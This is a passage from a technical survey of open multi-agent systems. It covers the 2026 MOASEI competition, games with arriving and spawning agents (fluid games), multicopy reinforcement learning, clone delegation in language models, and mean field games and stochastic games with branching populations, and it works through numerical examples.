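The Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI) holds an annual competition for such methods. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026), in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*, report on the second one, held in Cyprus in May 2026. It had four tracks: wildfire fighting, the same with changing equipment, defending a computer network against a changing team of attackers, and ride-sharing with passengers who appear over time. Eight teams registered but only one, DLC, submitted a final entry, for ride-sharing. DLC plans routes for all the drivers and replans whenever a passenger appears. The organisers ran it and several simple rules through 213 episodes:

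| Policy | Passengers delivered | Average wait | Average ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLC | 13.62 | 24.13 | 34.87 |
| Greedy, "global" version | 15.38 | 25.48 | 12.14 |
| Greedy, "focus" version | 14.54 | 30.04 | 12.07 |
| First in, first out, better version | 10.80 | 39.72 | 14.21 |
| Random | 7.40 | 31.28 | 48.55 |

DLC won as the only entrant, but the better greedy rule delivered more passengers and kept them in the car for about a third as long. Ride-sharing is also the one track in which only the tasks change, so the 2026 results provide no evidence about agents that arrive or leave. The first competition, in 2025, did have entries in the wildfire and network tracks. Patino and colleagues report that the strongest wildfire entries did about as well as the best simple rule. PLATO's large leads over such rules are therefore unusual, and the researchers who reported them also help run the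 competition and its wildfire simulation, so an independent test would make the leads more convincing.

### Rivals who may turn up later

The agents in the wildfire example all want the same thing, but Bernhard and Deschamps (2016), in *Dynamic equilibrium in games with randomly arriving players*, analyse arrivals among players who each maximise their own payoff. In their introductory example, a man has been perfectly cloned, and every minute another clone may show up and stay. Nobody knows how many there will be. The players know the current number at every step and are uncertain only about the future number, whereas players in a Poisson game don't know the current number.

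At most one newcomer arrives at each step, with a probability *p* that may depend on how many players, *m*, are already there. A strategy gives an action for every combination of time, state of the world and number of players. Let *V*^*m* be the value of being one of *m* identical players from the next step on, and *r* a discount factor. Each player then chooses an action to maximise

today's payoff + *r* × [(1 − *p*) *V*^*m* + *p* *V*^(*m*+1)],

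where both values depend on the state that today's actions lead to. Nothing has any value after the last step, so the players can solve the final step first and work backwards. Bernhard and Deschamps prove that an equilibrium always exists for a finite number of steps if players may randomise. With no final step, they need a cap on the number of players to make the calculation feasible. They argue that the cap does little harm, because very large numbers arise only late, when discounting has made payoffs negligible.

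Players can also leave at random in this framework. If the probability that one of *m* players leaves is *q*, each player has a *q*/*m* chance of leaving. A player who leaves gets nothing afterwards. A player who returns counts as a new player, unlike in the open Dec-POMDP.

Their simplest example is a monopolist that may face a competitor in the second of two periods. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, production is free and there is no discounting. Prices are sticky, so 40 per cent of each period's output sells at the previous period's price. The monopolist starts from the ordinary monopoly price of 0.5, and its best output in the first period depends on the chance of a rival:

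| Chance that a rival arrives | First-period output | Price at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.43 |

If the monopolist is sure that no rival will enter, it limits output now to keep the price high in the second period. The more likely a rival is to enter, the less that high price is worth to the monopolist, so it sells more now. Customers therefore pay a lower price even if no rival ever enters.

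### Newcomers who change the best choice

An arrival can also change what the existing agents should do when all the agents share a goal. Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, studies this in a bandit problem, where agents repeatedly choose among options whose average rewards they have to learn. Suppose two agents each earn 0.6 on average from option X and 0.5 from option Y. X is better for the group, with a total of 1.2 against 1.0. If a third agent arrives who earns 0.2 from X and 0.9 from Y, option Y becomes better, with a total of 1.9 against 1.4, although the first two agents' rewards haven't changed.

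Xu measures performance by regret, the reward that the group loses by not choosing the option that is best for its current members. Newcomers bring estimates of their own rewards, and because these estimates can be wrong, some regret is unavoidable. Suppose 100 agents arrive, each with an error of 0.1, and each stays for a single round. The errors sum to 10, and in the worst case no method can keep expected regret below half of that, or 5, because each newcomer affects which option is best before anyone can observe its actual rewards.

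Regret does stop growing if one option eventually stays best by a clear margin and the group's uncertainty becomes small enough for its method to find that option. An option can keep such a lead, for instance, when the group is so large that no newcomer can change which option is best. Learning is also easier if similar agents have similar rewards, because the group can then use what it learned from members who have left.

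### Who decides who enters

In these models, agents arrive at random under rules the modeller sets, and no agent chooses who arrives. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that arrivals and departures are independent of the agents' policies. Xu calls the changes in the best option "endogenous", but only because arrivals alter the group's total rewards.

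The monopolist in Bernhard and Deschamps's example cannot affect entry either. A rival is equally likely to arrive at any price, so the monopolist never cuts its price to deter one, though a low price might keep rivals away in a real market.

The open Dec-POMDP gives agents more influence over who is present, because the next coalition can depend on the joint action. A robot that saves its suppressant can stay longer, and a modeller could add an alarm that makes a reserve robot more likely to come. Saleh Abadi and colleagues give agents less influence in TANDEM, where agents have no action for leaving and leave only when their state forces them to. Even with an alarm in the open Dec-POMDP, the reserve robot would already be on the list *N*, with its actions and observations defined in advance, and the whole team would share one reward. No robot would have to consider whether a newcomer would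 leave it individually better or worse off, as an agent that can create others must.

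## Spawning as a move in the game

In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shishir Sharma, Doina Precup and Theodore Perkins treat the creation of an agent as a move that other agents can choose. An existing agent decides whether to spawn, and the new agent then makes its own decisions. Their examples from outside computing are a cell that divides and a company that spins off a division. They contrast their model with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and builds new units during a match. One central policy controls all of AlphaStar's units, so a new unit adds no decision-maker. Evolutionary game theory also differs from their model, because successful strategies spread through a population without any individual deciding to reproduce.

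### The parts of a fluid game

The full name of the model is the partially observable fluid stochastic game. It has nine parts:

- a finite set of *N* agents, containing everyone who could ever be present
- a set of states of the world
- an alive function, which gives the set of living agents in each state
- a set of actions for each living agent, one of which is "spawn"
- a set of possible observations for each agent
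- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of the living
- an observation function for each agent, which gives the probability of each observation in each state
- a reward function for each agent
- a discount factor between 0 and 1

The open Dec-POMDP has one reward for the whole team, but here each agent has its own, so a parent and its offspring can have different goals.

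Suppose agents 1 and 2 live by a pond, each can fish or spawn, and the population ceiling *N* is 3. If one of them spawns, the number of possible joint actions rises from four to eight. The population is then at its ceiling, so further attempts to spawn have no effect. In the experiments, a newborn takes the lowest number that no living agent has, so here it is agent 3.

### Why an equilibrium exists

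Sharma and colleagues prove that these games have a Nash equilibrium by turning them into games with a fixed list of all *N* potential agents as players. In any state where an agent is not alive, its only action is "do nothing", its reward is 0, and the transition function ignores it. In the pond example, agent 3 is now a player from the first day. Before it is born, it has only one option, so there are still 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 possible joint actions.

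This game meets the conditions of a theorem in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964). The theorem covers games with a finite number of players and states, in which players discount the future. A player's available actions may differ from state to state, and the new proof uses this to give unborn players a single action. Fink proved that such a game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, where each player's choice, possibly randomised, depends only on the current state.

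His proof fixes a strategy for every player. Discounting ensures that each player has exactly one best achievable value in each state against the others' strategies, and the strategies that achieve these values are the player's best replies. A fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium, as in Nash's proof.

The last step is to delete the entries of agents who are not alive. This changes nothing for the living agents, because an unborn agent had no choice to make and no influence on anyone. But the equilibrium also specifies what agent 3 will do once it is born, and that behaviour has to be best for agent 3. A parent in this model therefore can't create an obedient child unless obedience serves the child's own reward.

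### When the agents cannot see the state

Sharma and colleagues state the theorem for every fluid game, including those in which agents have only partial observations, but their proof covers only games in which every agent knows the state. This is because all players in Fink's game know the state when they choose. Suppose the pond is sometimes full and sometimes nearly empty, and in equilibrium agent 1 spawns only when the pond is full. Agent 1 can't follow this strategy if it can't see how many fish there are.

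Fink remarks that his result still holds if the players may use only strategies from some closed convex set. The strategies that treat a full pond and an empty pond alike form such a set, but the remark does not close the gap, because his proof needs a strategy that is best in every state at once. If spawning is best when the pond is full and fishing is best when it is empty, no strategy that treats the two alike can be best in both, so the proof fails.

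An equilibrium does exist if agents can base their choices on everything they have observed and done. If the number of rounds is limited, each agent has only finitely many plans, and Nash's theorem applies. If the number is unlimited, discounting makes distant rounds negligible, and a standard extension of Nash's theorem gives the same result, provided the sets of states, actions and observations are finite. But these strategies are no longer stationary, and an agent may have to remember more and more as the game goes on.

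Another approach is to treat the players' shared beliefs about hidden facts as the state. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, note that this creates uncountably many states even if the original game is finite. They instead let players use only their most recent information, up to a fixed length. An equilibrium of this simpler game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, and ε shrinks as the memory gets longer. The result requires that old information loses its influence on beliefs over time, and that beliefs based on shared information do not depend on the players' strategies. A fluid game would have to meet both conditions, and the second is hard to meet if agents spawn in response to things only they have seen.

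### Threats to spawn

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose the pond yields 12 fish a day, shared equally among the living, and spawning is free. Before the fishing starts, agent 2 can promise agent 1 one fish or refuse. Agent 1 then decides whether to spawn. Agent 1 threatens to spawn if agent 2 refuses, but spawning would cut everyone's share, including its own, from 6 fish to 4.

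If agent 2 believes the threat, it gives in and keeps 5 fish, which is better than 4. Agent 1 gets 7 and never has to spawn. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if agent 2 refused, agent 1 would get 4 by spawning and 6 by doing nothing, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its strategies must be in equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. Here agent 2 refuses and agent 1 does not spawn. Sharma and colleagues prove that a fluid game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium under three further assumptions: the game has a last round, every agent sees all past actions, and no agent forgets what it has seen or done. They put the agents' simultaneous moves in order, without letting any agent see earlier moves from the same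 round, and then solve the game backwards from the last round.

The proof treats the start of each round as the start of a subgame. This is correct if everyone knows the state. If the state is hidden, players may not be able to work it out even after seeing all past actions, and then the round does not begin a subgame. The theorem still holds, because every finite game in which players forget nothing has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But the only subgame may be the whole game, in which case every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

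The threat was empty because agent 1 cared only about its own fish. If it maximised its lineage's total, it would spawn whether or not agent 2 paid, and agent 2 would have no reason to pay. A modeller can write any reward function, so either attitude is possible, but nothing in the model explains why a parent would value its offspring.

### The price of a fixed list

The list of potential agents makes the proof short, but the list must be finite. Fink notes that his result extends to a countably infinite set of states if costs are bounded. The number of players is still finite, so a population that can grow without limit needs a different argument.

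As in the open Dec-POMDP, the modeller also has to define agents who may never exist. A name on the list also does not identify a particular child. In the pond example, agent 3 is the child of agent 1 in some histories and of agent 2 in others. The state can record which parent it has, but mathematically agent 3 is the same player either way.

Agents in this model never die, and Sharma and colleagues leave death to future work. Their reduction could handle death by giving dead agents nothing to do, as it does with unborn ones. The reward of 0 has no effect on unborn agents, because they can't choose whether to be born. But if dead agents also received 0, a living agent that expected only losses would choose death if any of its actions could bring it about. Reusing a dead agent's number would cause another problem. If agent 2 died and a newborn took its number, the reduction would treat the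 two as one player, and agent 2 would act during its life as if the newborn's rewards were its own.

Merging is harder to add because the model has no rule for combining two agents' goals. The modeller could make one agent idle and give the second agent more actions, but the second agent would keep its old reward function.

### Two ways to pay for a capture

Most of the experiments use Predator-Prey, a game on a square grid in which a capture needs two predators next to the same prey. A capture is worth 5. Every living predator receives the full 5 under the size-constant rule, while the living predators divide it equally under the size-inverse rule.

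| Team size | Size-constant: each | Size-constant: total | Size-inverse: each | Size-inverse: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 5 |

The living also share the cost of each spawn. In the main experiment this cost was 10 under the size-inverse rule and 50 under the size-constant rule. Suppose two predators would catch 20 prey between them, and one of them could spawn a third at the start. Leaving aside the small cost of each time step, the three would have to catch at least this many prey for the spawn to pay:

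| Whose reward must rise | Size-inverse, spawn cost 10 | Size-constant, spawn cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Each original predator's | 34 | 26 |
| The team's total | 23 | 17 |

With 33 captures under the size-inverse rule, for example, each of the three predators receives 55. The original two each lose 5 for the spawn, which leaves them with 50, the same as they would have had without a third predator. The team's total, however, would rise from 100 to 155.

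The 17 in the table is lower than the 20 prey that two predators catch alone. Under the size-constant rule, a high total reward doesn't show that a team is productive. Adding a member can raise the total even if the team then catches less, because one more predator collects each reward.

### How many agents the learners created

The main experiment started with two predators and 42 prey on a 21×21 grid, and allowed at most ten predators. An episode ended when the predators had caught all the prey or after 100 steps. Sharma and colleagues compared four learning methods. IQL and PPO train each agent on its own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment. MAPPO adds a critic that receives more information than any single agent. VDN adds up the agents' estimated values and trains the agents to maximise the total.

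Under the size-inverse rule, VDN converged on spawning about six predators. Agents trained to maximise their own reward had little incentive to spawn, since every extra predator reduced the others' shares. Under the size-constant rule, VDN and MAPPO filled all ten places, while IQL and PPO did not. According to Sharma and colleagues, ten was the best number even for an individual predator, so IQL and PPO failed to maximise even individual reward.

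These learners needed help to discover spawning, because agents that explore at random tend to get stuck with far too many or far too few companions. Sharma and colleagues therefore varied the starting and maximum numbers of agents between training episodes. For IQL and VDN, they also made random spawning rare at first and more common later, so that agents could learn to hunt in small teams before they had to manage large ones.

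A further experiment tested whether a team can adjust its size to the task. On a 25×25 grid with 20, 40, 60 or 80 prey, a fluid team trained with VDN competed against fixed teams of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each predator beyond the second reduced the team's reward by 10, with the deduction applied afterwards for fixed teams. A team of ten therefore lost 80, out of a possible 100 with 20 prey or 400 with 80 prey. Small fixed teams did best when prey were scarce, and large ones did best when prey were plentiful. The fluid team grew with the number of prey and did about as well as the best fixed team each time, partly because each predator was told how many prey remained on the grid, even though it could see only the 11×11 area around it.

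In Level-Based Foraging, agents have to decide what kind of agent to create. Each agent and each item of food has a level, and agents can collect an item if their levels add up to at least the level of the food. The game starts with one agent of level 1 and one of level 2, and food of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. A child has its parent's level, spawning costs 1, and there can be at most four agents. An item is worth its level, so the best possible totals before step costs are:

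| Agents spawned | Combined level | Food within reach | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| One of level 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| One of level 2 | 5 | All | 13 |
| Two of level 1 | 5 | All | 12 |

PPO, MAPPO and VDN all learned to spawn exactly one agent of level 2. IQL came close, with more variation between runs.

The parent also gains from spawning, which may have helped. Agents share an item in proportion to their levels, so at first the level-2 agent can earn 2 from the level-2 item and 2 from the level-3 item. If it spawns a child and they earn equal amounts, each can get about 6, and the parent's share of the spawn cost is only 0.5. A selfish agent should therefore make the same choice as one that cares about the team.

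In PuddleBridge, an 8×8 grid, an agent has to get past a wall to reach a goal. If a gate is open, it can walk there alone. If the gate is closed, the only route leads through puddles, and an agent in one puddle can move to the next only by standing on top of another agent. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, split equally among the living agents. Spawning carries a penalty of 1, and each living agent receives a penalty of 0.1 per step. Sharma and colleagues trained the agents with VDN, using a separate network for each. The first agent learned to go alone when the gate was open and to spawn a partner when it was closed.

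Selfish and shared interests also align here. Suppose the route through the puddles takes 20 steps. The parent then receives 5, loses 1 for the spawn and 2 for the steps, and ends with 2. If it stays alone behind the closed gate, it loses 0.1 a step for 100 steps and ends with −10. The partner underneath gets an equal share of the prize, so it sacrifices nothing.

The experiments show that existing methods can learn when to spawn and sometimes which agent to spawn, but they are weaker evidence about equilibria between parents and offspring with conflicting aims. In Predator-Prey, all living agents receive the same reward and use the same learned network, so a parent's aims never conflict with its child's.

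### Copies that serve one task

Proposals for software that copies itself are much older than fluid games. In *Agent Cloning*, Shehory, Sycara and colleagues (1998) proposed that an agent with more work than its computer can handle should be able to clone itself, pass tasks to others, die or merge. They argued that this approach includes two older remedies, handing over tasks and moving to another machine. An agent that clones itself onto a second machine and then dies on the first has in effect moved. Their agents have more operations available than those in the fluid game, but the operations are meant to balance workload, which can be a problem even when all the agents want the same thing.

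*Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) studies an agent that copies itself to do a single task more reliably. Its model is a wireless network in which devices move around and messages often get lost. Sending several copies of a message makes it more likely that one arrives, but every copy uses capacity. The agent therefore adds up the costs of all its copies but counts only the reward of the most successful one.

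Suppose a delivery is worth 10, each copy costs 2, and copies succeed or fail independently. The expected result is:

| Chance that a copy succeeds | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | **7.5** | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | **3.5** | 2.8 |
| 20% | **0.0** | −0.4 | −1.1 |

A second copy is worth making only in the middle case, because at 95 per cent it is rarely needed and at 20 per cent it is too likely to fail.

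Wolfe and colleagues found a similar pattern on a grid with three bridges, one short and narrow, one long and wide, and one in between. An agent could send at most one copy across each bridge, and random sideways steps could make the copies fall off. With no randomness, the agent sent one copy. It sent more as the randomness increased, but went back to one when both the randomness and the penalty per step were high.

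Counting only the best result also changes which actions are worth taking. In one of their examples, a stable option averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy option averages 5 with a standard deviation of 30. A single agent should choose the stable option. But the better of two results averages about 11 with the stable option and about 22 with the noisy one, so two copies should both choose the noisy option.

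Copies have more reason to act differently when they are likely to fail together. When Wolfe and colleagues allowed several copies on one bridge, the agent often sent them all over the short one, because one copy's fall did not affect the others. When they then broke one bridge at random in every episode, so that every copy on it failed, the agent usually spread its copies over at least two bridges.

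The standard approach that Wolfe and colleagues used for comparison trains the copies by rewarding only the best one for reaching the goal. This makes the copies rivals, and each has to remember the others' first actions to predict its own reward. The multicopy method instead trains every copy to reach the goal as well as it can, and considers only the best result when choosing how many copies to send and where. After 7,500 training episodes, it generally did better than the comparison method, by a factor of up to 12 when a bridge was broken and randomness was high. The method depends on the copies not interacting after they separate. Messages in a real network can delay each other, which the experiments leave out.

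Language models can also learn to delegate work to copies of themselves. In *General learned delegation by clones*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to hand parts of a problem to clones that run the same network in separate conversations. The main instance then combines their answers. On long arithmetic problems, the trained system solved more problems than the original model and generated fewer tokens (pieces of text), averaging 930 instead of 1,924.

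The whole group shares one reward, which depends mainly on whether the root's final answer is right. A clone can therefore fail and still get credit because the root succeeds anyway, or do its sum correctly and get blamed for the root's mistake. Li and colleagues would ideally compare each result with what would have happened without that clone, but this requires rerunning everything the root did afterwards. Instead, they exclude from training any clone that returns no readable answer. Some clones still get blamed unfairly, but after eight training runs without the rule, they judged it necessary for stable learning.

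Their reward also subtracts penalties for long outputs, one for the root and one for the clone with the largest excess. A second clone that writes no more than the first therefore adds nothing to the clone penalty, whereas Wolfe and colleagues penalize every copy. An extra clone still increases the root's penalty if the root has to write longer instructions for it.

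## Populations that reproduce without a ceiling

A fluid game has a population ceiling, but a branching process, the standard model of reproducing cells and particles, has none. Each member of a generation independently leaves a random number of offspring, which then reproduce in the same way.

Suppose each member dies childless with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves three offspring. The average is 1.5, so a single founder has about 58 descendants in the tenth generation on average. But the line may also die out. Let *x* be the probability that it does. Either the founder is childless, or it has three offspring and all three of their lines die out, so

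*x* = 1/2 + *x*³/2.

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, which are 0.618 and 1. The smaller one is correct. The chance that the line is extinct is 0.5 within one generation, 0.563 within two and 0.589 within three, and it keeps rising towards 0.618 without passing it. In the other 38 per cent of cases, the population eventually exceeds any limit.

Nobody makes a choice in this process. The models below add choices, and they differ mainly in who makes them.

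### A game against the crowd

A mean field game has so many players that no single one affects the crowd. According to *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025), it approximates a game with finitely many players well if they are numerous, homogeneous and anonymous. Anonymous players respond to how many others are in each place, but not to who they are. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) points out that a player who takes the crowd as given faces an ordinary optimisation problem with no opponents. The problem becomes a game because the crowd that players take as given must match the one that forms when they all solve it. For example, commuters may choose when to leave home from a traffic forecast, and in equilibrium the forecast is still right after they have all acted on it.

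Most mean field games have a constant population. *N-Player Games and Mean-Field Games with Absorption* (Campi and Fischer, 2018) lets players leave when they reach a boundary. *Mean Field Games with Branching* (Claisse, Ren and Tan, 2019) also lets them reproduce.

Each player in the model has a position, which could be a place or an amount of wealth. The player controls how its position changes, but random noise also affects it. The player leaves at a random time, at a rate that can depend on its position, its action and the crowd. A random number of successors then start where it left. The player incurs a running cost while it is in the game and a final cost if it is still there at the end, and its successors incur their own costs.

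A parent and its offspring are therefore never in the game together, so they never compete, whereas in a fluid game they can. A dividing cell counts as one player leaving and two arriving, even if an observer would call one of the two the original.

### Family-tree labels

The initial players are numbered 1 to *n*. If player 3 leaves two successors, they are 31 and 32, and the first successor of 32 is 321. Each label therefore records a player's whole line of descent, unlike an agent's number in a fluid game. The lineage of player 3 consists of all players whose labels begin with 3.

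The set of possible labels is infinite, but only finitely many players are alive at any time if the departure rate and the expected number of successors are bounded. Suppose there are 100 players at the start, each player leaves at a rate of 0.5 a year, and two successors always replace each player who leaves. The expected population after ten years is 100 × e⁵, or about 14,800. The actual population in a particular run could be much larger, because the model has no ceiling on population size.

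### A population whose total can change

In an ordinary mean field game, the crowd is a probability distribution, so its total is always 1. Claisse and colleagues instead divide the number of players in each place by the initial number of players. If 100 players have become 60 on the left and 90 on the right, the crowd is 0.6 and 0.9, with a total of 1.5. This makes the crowd a finite measure, whose total can rise or fall. If they divided by the current number of players, the total would always be 1, and a player could respond to the crowd's shape but not its size.

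An equilibrium satisfies three conditions:

1. All the players expect the same crowd at each moment.
2. Every player, in every generation, minimises its own expected cost against that crowd.
3. The crowd that results is the one they expected.

As *n* grows, random differences between family trees average out. The crowd in the third condition is therefore the expected population descended from one typical initial player.

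### The two equations

In the simplest version, steering at speed *a* costs ½*a*² per unit of time, and the departure rate γ depends only on position. Let *u* be the lowest expected cost that a player at a given place and time still has to pay, and *m* the density of the crowd. Let *R* be the expected number of successors, which also depends on position. The first equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + Δ*u* − ½|∇*u*|² − γ*u* + *f* = 0.

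- ∂*u*/∂*t* is the change in the remaining cost as time passes.
- Δ*u* is the effect of noise, which raises expected cost where *u* curves upwards.
- −½|∇*u*|² is what the player saves by steering. The best direction is straight down the slope of *u*, at a speed equal to the slope, and this term is the benefit minus the cost of steering.
- −γ*u* reflects the chance of leaving, after which the player pays nothing more.
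- *f* is the running cost, which can depend on the crowd.

The second equation describes how the crowd changes:

∂*m*/∂*t* = Δ*m* + ∇·(*m*∇*u*) + γ(*R* − 1)*m*.

The first term on the right describes spreading caused by noise, and the second describes movement caused by steering. The last term, which is new, describes the effect of departures. Players leave at rate γ, and each departure changes the population by *R* − 1 on average.

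The first equation is solved backwards in time from the final cost, and the second forwards from the initial population. In general they must be solved together, because the costs depend on the population, which in turn depends on the controls players choose.

*R* appears only in the second equation, so a player's own cost does not depend on how many successors it leaves. If players minimised the total cost of their lineage instead, the term −γ*u* would become γ(*R* − 1)*u*, because each successor would inherit the same expected cost. With γ = 0.2 and *R* = 1.5, the term would change from −0.2*u* to +0.1*u*.

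### What the theorems establish

Claisse and colleagues prove that these equations have a solution if the costs and rates are bounded and smooth enough. They start with any expected crowd, solve the first equation for the best steering, and use that steering in the second equation to find the resulting crowd. A fixed-point theorem shows that this procedure leaves at least one crowd unchanged. A second theorem covers the case where departure rates depend on the player's action and players can randomise their actions at every moment.

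They also show that the solution of the simple version is an approximate equilibrium when the population is large but finite. The most that a player can reduce its expected cost by deviating, ε, shrinks towards zero as the number of initial players grows, because one player makes up only 1/*n* of the population. This expected cost is calculated at the start of the game and counts a player who is never born as having zero cost. A player with a 1 per cent chance of being born might therefore still gain up to 100ε by deviating once it exists. Claisse and colleagues leave open whether every equilibrium of the finite games approaches an equilibrium of the limiting game.

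If the departure rate and the distribution of successors are the same everywhere, the population grows or shrinks at a known rate whatever the players do. With a departure rate of 0.2 a year and an average of 1.5 successors, it grows by a factor of e^(0.1*t*) after *t* years, or about 2.7 after ten. Dividing the crowd by this factor gives the usual equation for a constant population. In this case, the equilibrium is unique under the usual conditions, which roughly mean that players dislike crowded places. The proof of uniqueness fails when the rates depend on position.

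### When some places produce more successors

The numerical example has rates of that kind. Players start around position 0 and have one unit of time. Each wants to finish near position 5 and, less strongly, near the average position of the players then alive. The departure rate is 0.2 everywhere, but a player who leaves from position *x* has on average 1 + (λ/0.2)*x*² successors. When λ is 0.35, the average is one successor at position 0 and eight at position 2.

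Without this effect (λ = 0), Claisse and colleagues' formula gives an average final position of about 2.4, because going all the way to 5 would take too much effort. When λ is 0.35, the average is about 4.9. The players steer harder because they want to be near an average that will be further out, but that alone would raise the average only to about 2.9. The rest of the increase occurs because the players furthest out leave the most successors.

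As λ increases, the average rises past 5, and eventually the model stops producing plausible results. If the players expect a final average of ρ, their steering and reproduction produce an average of θ(5 + 0.5ρ), where θ increases with λ. In equilibrium the two averages are equal, so ρ = 5θ/(1 − 0.5θ). If θ is 1.8, the average is 90. If θ is 2, which happens when λ is near 0.5, there is no finite solution. If θ is 2.2, the average is −110, so the players head away from their target because they expect everyone else to do so. This solution is consistent, but it's hard to believe real players would settle on it. When λ is near 0.54, the variance of the positions becomes infinite. The existence theorems do not apply here because they require a bounded expected number of successors.

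### What is best for a player, its lineage and everyone

Claisse and colleagues stress that players who each minimise their own cost do not minimise the cost of the whole population, because their choices affect when they leave and where their successors start.

Suppose an agent can stay and earn 1, or leave and let two successors earn 0.6 each.

| What the agent maximises | Stay | Two successors take over |
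|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | **1** | 0 |
| The average payoff in its lineage | **1** | 0.6 |
| The total payoff of its lineage | 1 | **1.2** |

(The average covers only those who earn. If it included the agent that left, it would be 0.4, and staying would still be better.)

A modeller could make a selfish agent choose replacement by giving it a reward greater than 1 for leaving. The model allows this because a reward or cost of leaving is equivalent to a change in the running cost. For example, a leaving cost of 3 at a departure rate of 0.2 adds 0.6 to the running cost.

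Suppose nothing limits the population and the successors face the same choice, with earnings reduced in the same proportion. After ten rounds of replacement there are 1,024 agents, each earning 0.006, and the total is 6.2. Each further round raises the total by 20 per cent. Unless there is a last round or a ceiling on the population, an agent that maximises its lineage's total has no best plan, because one more round of replacement is always better.

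Maximising each lineage's total does not maximise the population's total. Suppose there are 100 initial agents, and crowding cuts everyone's earnings by 30 per cent if they all choose replacement, and by less if fewer do. No single lineage noticeably affects crowding, and each earns 20 per cent more from replacement than from staying, whatever the others do. If every agent serves its lineage, they all choose replacement and the population earns 100 × 1.2 × 0.7, or 84, whereas selfish agents would stay and earn 100.

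Individual objectives also make the mathematics harder. Many proofs in ordinary optimisation rely on the optimal plan having a cost no higher than that of any other plan. This can fail here for a player born during the game. Suppose a game lasts ten years and each player incurs a cost of 1 a year. A successor's total cost is 6 if it is born in year 4 and 2 if it is born in year 8. If its parent deviates and stays longer, the successor is born later and has a lower cost, even though it plays no better. Claisse and colleagues therefore could not extend the standard proofs of uniqueness and convergence. To prove existence, they had to construct an optimal family tree by joining each player's optimal behaviour to that of its successors.

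The model can also include newcomers from outside, or successors who start at a different position from the one their parent left. If position stands for wealth, a player with 10 could leave 5 to each of two successors, which is a split in the terms used here.

### One objective for the whole population

*Controlled Interacting Branching Diffusion Processes* (Ocello, 2026) studies branching populations with a single objective. The cost is the sum of the running costs of all living members, plus a final cost that depends on the whole population. A plan gives each member an action, which can affect how the member moves, when it dies and how many offspring it leaves. The members make no choices of their own, so there is effectively one player.

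Costs and movements depend on where the members are and not on their labels, so we need only consider plans that give the same action to all members in the same position. Ocello proves that an optimal plan exists under certain conditions on growth and convexity. Ocello shows that the nearly optimal plans form a compact set and that the cost cannot jump upwards in the limit of a sequence of plans. A minimum must then exist, as it does for a continuous function on a closed interval. The single objective allows this more direct proof, which is unavailable when each member minimises a different cost.

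In the agent example, a plan that maximises the population's total would account for crowding. It would replace all 100 agents if crowding were negligible, and none if the only other option were to replace all of them at a 30 per cent loss.

In *Optimal Control of McKean-Vlasov Branching Diffusion Processes*, Claisse, Kang and colleagues (2025) solve a similar problem for an infinitely large population. They show that the lowest achievable cost depends only on how many members are in each place, so the planner can ignore who descends from whom.

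### Two players who steer many entities

A branching concurrent stochastic game has two fixed players with opposite interests, and here too the entities that reproduce are not players (Etessami, Martinov and colleagues, 2018, *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games*). Each entity has one of finitely many types. In each generation, both players simultaneously choose an action for every living entity, and the entity's type and the two actions determine the probabilities of its possible sets of offspring. For example, the first player could be a doctor and the second the unknown factors in a disease, which a cautious modeller treats as an opponent. The model also suits software in which processes start other processes.

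Suppose the doctor chooses drug A or drug B for each cell, while the opponent makes the cell resistant to one of the two. A cell resistant to the drug it receives divides into three, and any other cell dies. If the doctor always chooses A, the opponent makes every cell resistant to A, and the number of cells triples in every generation. If the doctor tosses a coin for each cell, each has a 1/2 chance of dying, and the chance of extinction is 0.618, as in the first example. The opponent can prevent the doctor from doing better by also tossing a coin.

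Separate families develop independently, so the calculation has only one unknown for each type, even though the population can grow without limit. With two initial cells, for instance, the chance of extinction is 0.618², or 0.38. Each type has an equation like the one for *x*, except that its right-hand side is the value of a small game between the two players.

Etessami and colleagues mainly study reachability, where one player wants an entity of a certain type to appear at some point and the other wants to prevent it. The preventing player always has an optimal strategy that uses the same probabilities for every entity of a given type. The other player may have no optimal strategy, only strategies that come as close to the optimum as desired. So "reaching the type with certainty" can mean either that one strategy achieves probability 1 or that different strategies get arbitrarily close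 to it.

They give algorithms that decide both questions in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game's description. Exact probabilities are harder:

| Question | Reaching a type | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Can a player guarantee it with probability 1, or get arbitrarily close? | Polynomial time | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as the square-root sum problem |
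| Is its probability at least *p*? | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as the square-root sum problem | The same |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need far more time. The square-root sum problem asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. It is difficult because two such sums can be extremely close. When Etessami and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether it was even in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers a computer can check in polynomial time.

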